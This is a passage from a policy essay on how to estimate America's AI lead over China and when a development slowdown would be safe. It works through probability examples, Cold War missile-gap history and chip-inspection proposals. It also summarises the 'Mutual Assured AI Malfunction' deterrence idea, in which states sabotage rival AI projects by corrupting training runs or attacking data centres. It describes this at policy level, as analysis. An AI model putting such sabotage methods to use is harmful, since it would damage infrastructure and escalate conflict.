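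CAISI's estimate of eight months and AISI's of three to five are compatible because they concern different skills and different Chinese models, and Kimi K3 came out later than V4. The two-month estimate for V4 may only reflect which tests DeepSeek chose to report. The lag also depends on release schedules, since it is longest just before a strong Chinese model comes out and may be several months shorter the next day. An average over three years hides these jumps, and a figure from a single week may reflect little besides release timing.

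All of these measurements depend on models that outsiders could test. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese developers release their models as soon as they finish them, the true American lead is about six weeks longer than the announcement dates suggest, but if they hold models back for as long as Anthropic did, the delays cancel out.

The American lead could be much shorter if China has a secret model, and neither tests of public models nor published military papers can rule that out. A military could also be ahead in a narrow field, such as recognising ships in pictures from its own drones, while its country is behind in general AI, so a lead on general tests is little evidence of a lead in such fields.

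Past lags are also hard to use in planning a slowdown because Chinese developers fell seven months behind while American companies were working at full speed. An American slowdown would slow China too if much of Chinese progress comes from copying American models' answers, as Mahmood argues, but China would keep its pace if its progress comes mainly from its own research and chips. The measured lag is the same in both cases, but a six-month slowdown would be much riskier in the second.

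### A six-month slowdown

Suppose a government is considering a six-month slowdown of American AI while China's progress continues unchanged. The slowdown is safe if the American lead is longer than six months. Analysts give a mean estimate of 7 months for the lead, with a standard deviation of 3 months, which measures their uncertainty. Six months is a third of a standard deviation below the mean, so if the uncertainty follows a bell-shaped normal curve, there is a 63% chance that the lead is long enough.

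Whether 63% is enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that the slowdown is safe. If a safe slowdown is worth one unit and a mistaken one costs three, the government should go ahead only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3

which means when *p* is above 75%. It should not slow down for six months on this estimate. The table also shows what happens if a leak lowers the mean to 5 months, or if better evidence reduces the uncertainty.

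| Estimate of the lead | Chance it exceeds 6 months | Longest slowdown with a 75% chance of being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 7, standard deviation 3 | 63% | 5.0 months |
| Mean 5, standard deviation 3 | 37% | 3.0 months |
| Mean 7, standard deviation 1 | 84% | 6.3 months |

The leak wouldn't change a decision about a slowdown of exactly six months, because six months was already too long. The less dramatic evidence in the last row would change that decision, even though the mean stays the same. If the government can choose the length, the leak cuts the longest acceptable slowdown from five months to three.

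To have a 75% chance that the lead outlasts a six-month slowdown, the government could either increase the mean lead from 7 months to about 8, or keep the mean the same and halve the standard deviation of the estimate from 3 months to about 1.5. Export controls help increase the lead, and better testing helps reduce the uncertainty. Nobody knows which would be cheaper, but most of the public argument is about increasing the lead.

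The ratio of three to one is a judgement about values and risks, and people disagree about it more than about the lead. Two officials can therefore agree with everything in an intelligence report and recommend opposite policies. Someone who thinks that slowing down prevents disasters as bad as losing the lead might set the ratio at one to one. The threshold is then 50%, and the leak alone would reverse the decision. For someone who considers losing the lead ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%, and even the estimate with a standard deviation of one month falls short.

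### Widening the lead first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that the leading companies pace AI development. Qian quotes the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei argues that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. Amodei therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", to give them room to pace.

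The first part is the rule in the worked example, although Amodei states it as if the lead were known. The second part doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. If a lead of seven months is too short to allow any slowdown, people can say the same about a lead of ten. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. A policymaker could avoid this by stating in advance which probability and which length of slowdown would be enough.

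Planning for the worst case makes the problem more severe. McNamara said in 1967 that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. This had some logic for nuclear deterrence, because extra submarines cost money but did not make an attack on the United States more likely to succeed. The equivalent in AI is developing more powerful systems faster. If those systems are themselves dangerous, which is Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down, the worst case includes an accident at home. A planner who considers only the worst case about China overlooks that risk.

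Efforts to widen the lead could also make it harder to measure. Outsiders learn most of what they know about Chinese models from the weights that Chinese companies publish. If American pressure led those companies to keep their best models private, the mean lead in the worked example might rise from 7 months to 8 while the standard deviation doubled from 3 months to 6. The chance that the lead exceeds six months would stay at 63%, but the longest slowdown with a 75% chance of being safe would shrink from five months to about four.

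Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has an interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese developers. The Arms Control Association similarly says that missile estimates often came from organisations that gained from alarming ones. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its figures against those of testers who don't sell models, but it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the risk of being overtaken.

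### Do inflated estimates drive races?

Qian thinks fear of China depends less on measured capability than on other supposed advantages. Qian argues that China's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, so stories about star researchers returning to China are misleading. Qian concludes that neither factor would matter much during a slowdown.

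Qian's argument is convincing for a pause of a few months, because no country could train a new generation of scientists or build a chip industry in that time. It is much less convincing for a slowdown of several years. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips of its own, and Meituan says it has already trained a large model on such chips.

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a race driven by a mistaken estimate. The United States and Britain began their project largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and learned that Germany was far from building a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist who left Los Alamos because the fear of a German bomb no longer justified the work.

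The captured papers were accurate and easy to interpret but had little effect on policy. By then the United States had spent a great deal of money on the project and was at war with Japan. Kennedy's missile programme likewise continued after the estimate that had helped justify it was corrected. A correction is therefore most useful before budgets are approved and factories are built.

Low estimates can be dangerous too. Those of the late 1940s ended in a surprise and then an overreaction. The fear of 1957 also had a real cause, because the Soviets had flown an ICBM and were deliberately exaggerating how many they had. Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he did this, and Khrushchev answered that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The historian Timothy Naftali said on the JFK Library panel that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared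 that the Americans would exploit it. Taking a rival's boasts literally can lead to a race that the weaker side wanted to avoid.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A government that doesn't trust its estimate of the lead might try to make the lead matter less. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will sabotage any project that seems about to give one country lasting dominance. The threat of sabotage could deter every state from trying, much as nuclear retaliation deters a first strike. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The sabotage would begin with spying and could escalate to secretly corrupting a training run, then to cyberattacks on power plants and, at worst, missiles aimed at data centres.

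This strategy requires each state to recognise a dangerous project in time and tell it apart from ordinary business. Unlike a slowdown, it doesn't require anyone to know whether the lead is five months or eight, but many alarms could be false because dangerous projects should be rare. Suppose that one large foreign project in twenty is dangerous, and that spies flag 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

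Hendrycks and colleagues see this risk and want states to use the threat to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone. They also write that a state can expect an attack if *any* rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. With several rivals, the most alarmed intelligence service would in effect decide, as the US Air Force would have in 1960.

Barnett and Scher think that such a standoff stays stable only if countries can see a great deal of each other's projects. They also point out that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. Better security, which most people want for other reasons, would leave rivals with less accurate estimates and more reason to assume the worst.

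### Negotiated inspection

Inspection deals with the uncertainty directly. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin at once to visit data centres, count AI chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, because few factories can make the chips and a covert site may be hard to find. They also expect interviews and protection for whistleblowers to work well.

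Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One proposal is to limit how fast data can move between small groups of chips, so that they could still run models for users but could not efficiently work together on a large training run. Another is to attach a secure processor to each chip to confirm that it runs the declared programs. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test such a processor in under two years, but most of their other methods need years of research. Even sites with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring, since a country could spread a forbidden training run across many such sites.

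If a six-month slowdown started soon, only the simplest methods would be ready. They would narrow the estimate of China's resources much more than the estimate of its capability. Still, a chip count could rule out a secret training run several times larger than any public one, the possibility that most worries supporters of a longer lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt partly because no treaty could be enforced without verification. That criticism was fair in 2025 and still applies to any agreement that rests on promises. It applies less to a limited deal in which both countries open their largest data centres to inspection. The biggest obstacle to such a deal is political. China would have to admit foreign inspectors to the data centres it is using to catch up, and the United States would have to admit inspectors from a rival it accuses of stealing its technology.

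### Evidence that cannot be shown

Suppose an intelligence service learns the size of the lead, perhaps from a source inside a Chinese laboratory. If it publishes the evidence, the laboratory may find the source, but with only the conclusion, the people judging the policy can't tell whether the estimate is good.

On 29 January 1960, Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, defended the new missile estimate before two Senate committees in a closed session. When asked about Soviet launch failures, he said the information came from highly sensitive sources. Senator Stuart Symington asked whether Dulles didn't know the answer or didn't want to give it. Dulles had reason to protect his sources, but the senators couldn't check his numbers and stayed sceptical.

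Agencies also kept evidence from each other. The Air Force briefed senior officials on its own long list of suspected launch sites without giving the data to the committee responsible for missile intelligence. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to request the list formally. McNamara later said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that during the 1960 campaign he had not understood that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates.

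One remedy is to let trusted outsiders see the secrets. This worked well with the expert panel that noticed the slow pace of Soviet tests. The panel helped to lower the estimates, even though several of its members worked for companies or military offices that built missiles. For a future government AI project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a division to track adversaries' progress and a board of technical experts that can approve or block major steps. If the division belonged to the project, it would have a conflict of interest, because a frightening report about China would help the project get money and permission to continue. It would be safer for the board to commission a second estimate from people outside the project.

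Public tests of open-weight models avoid much of the problem, because anyone can repeat them and they put no spy at risk. Both sides of the debate can accept the results as a starting point. An agency with secret evidence could then say how far and in which direction that evidence moves the public figure, and how confident it is, without describing the source. If the agency published its old estimates after a few years, readers could learn whether its adjustments were usually right. Much of the wording about sources and coverage in the September 1961 estimate is still secret, but readers can still judge the estimate by its published numbers.

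Governments also keep their estimates secret less well than they hope. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main conclusion. The Soviets may already have known the earlier, inflated figures. The historian John Prados said on the JFK Library panel that they had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the national estimates. If Khrushchev saw those estimates, he knew how well his bluff was working, while the American public had only politicians' accounts of them.
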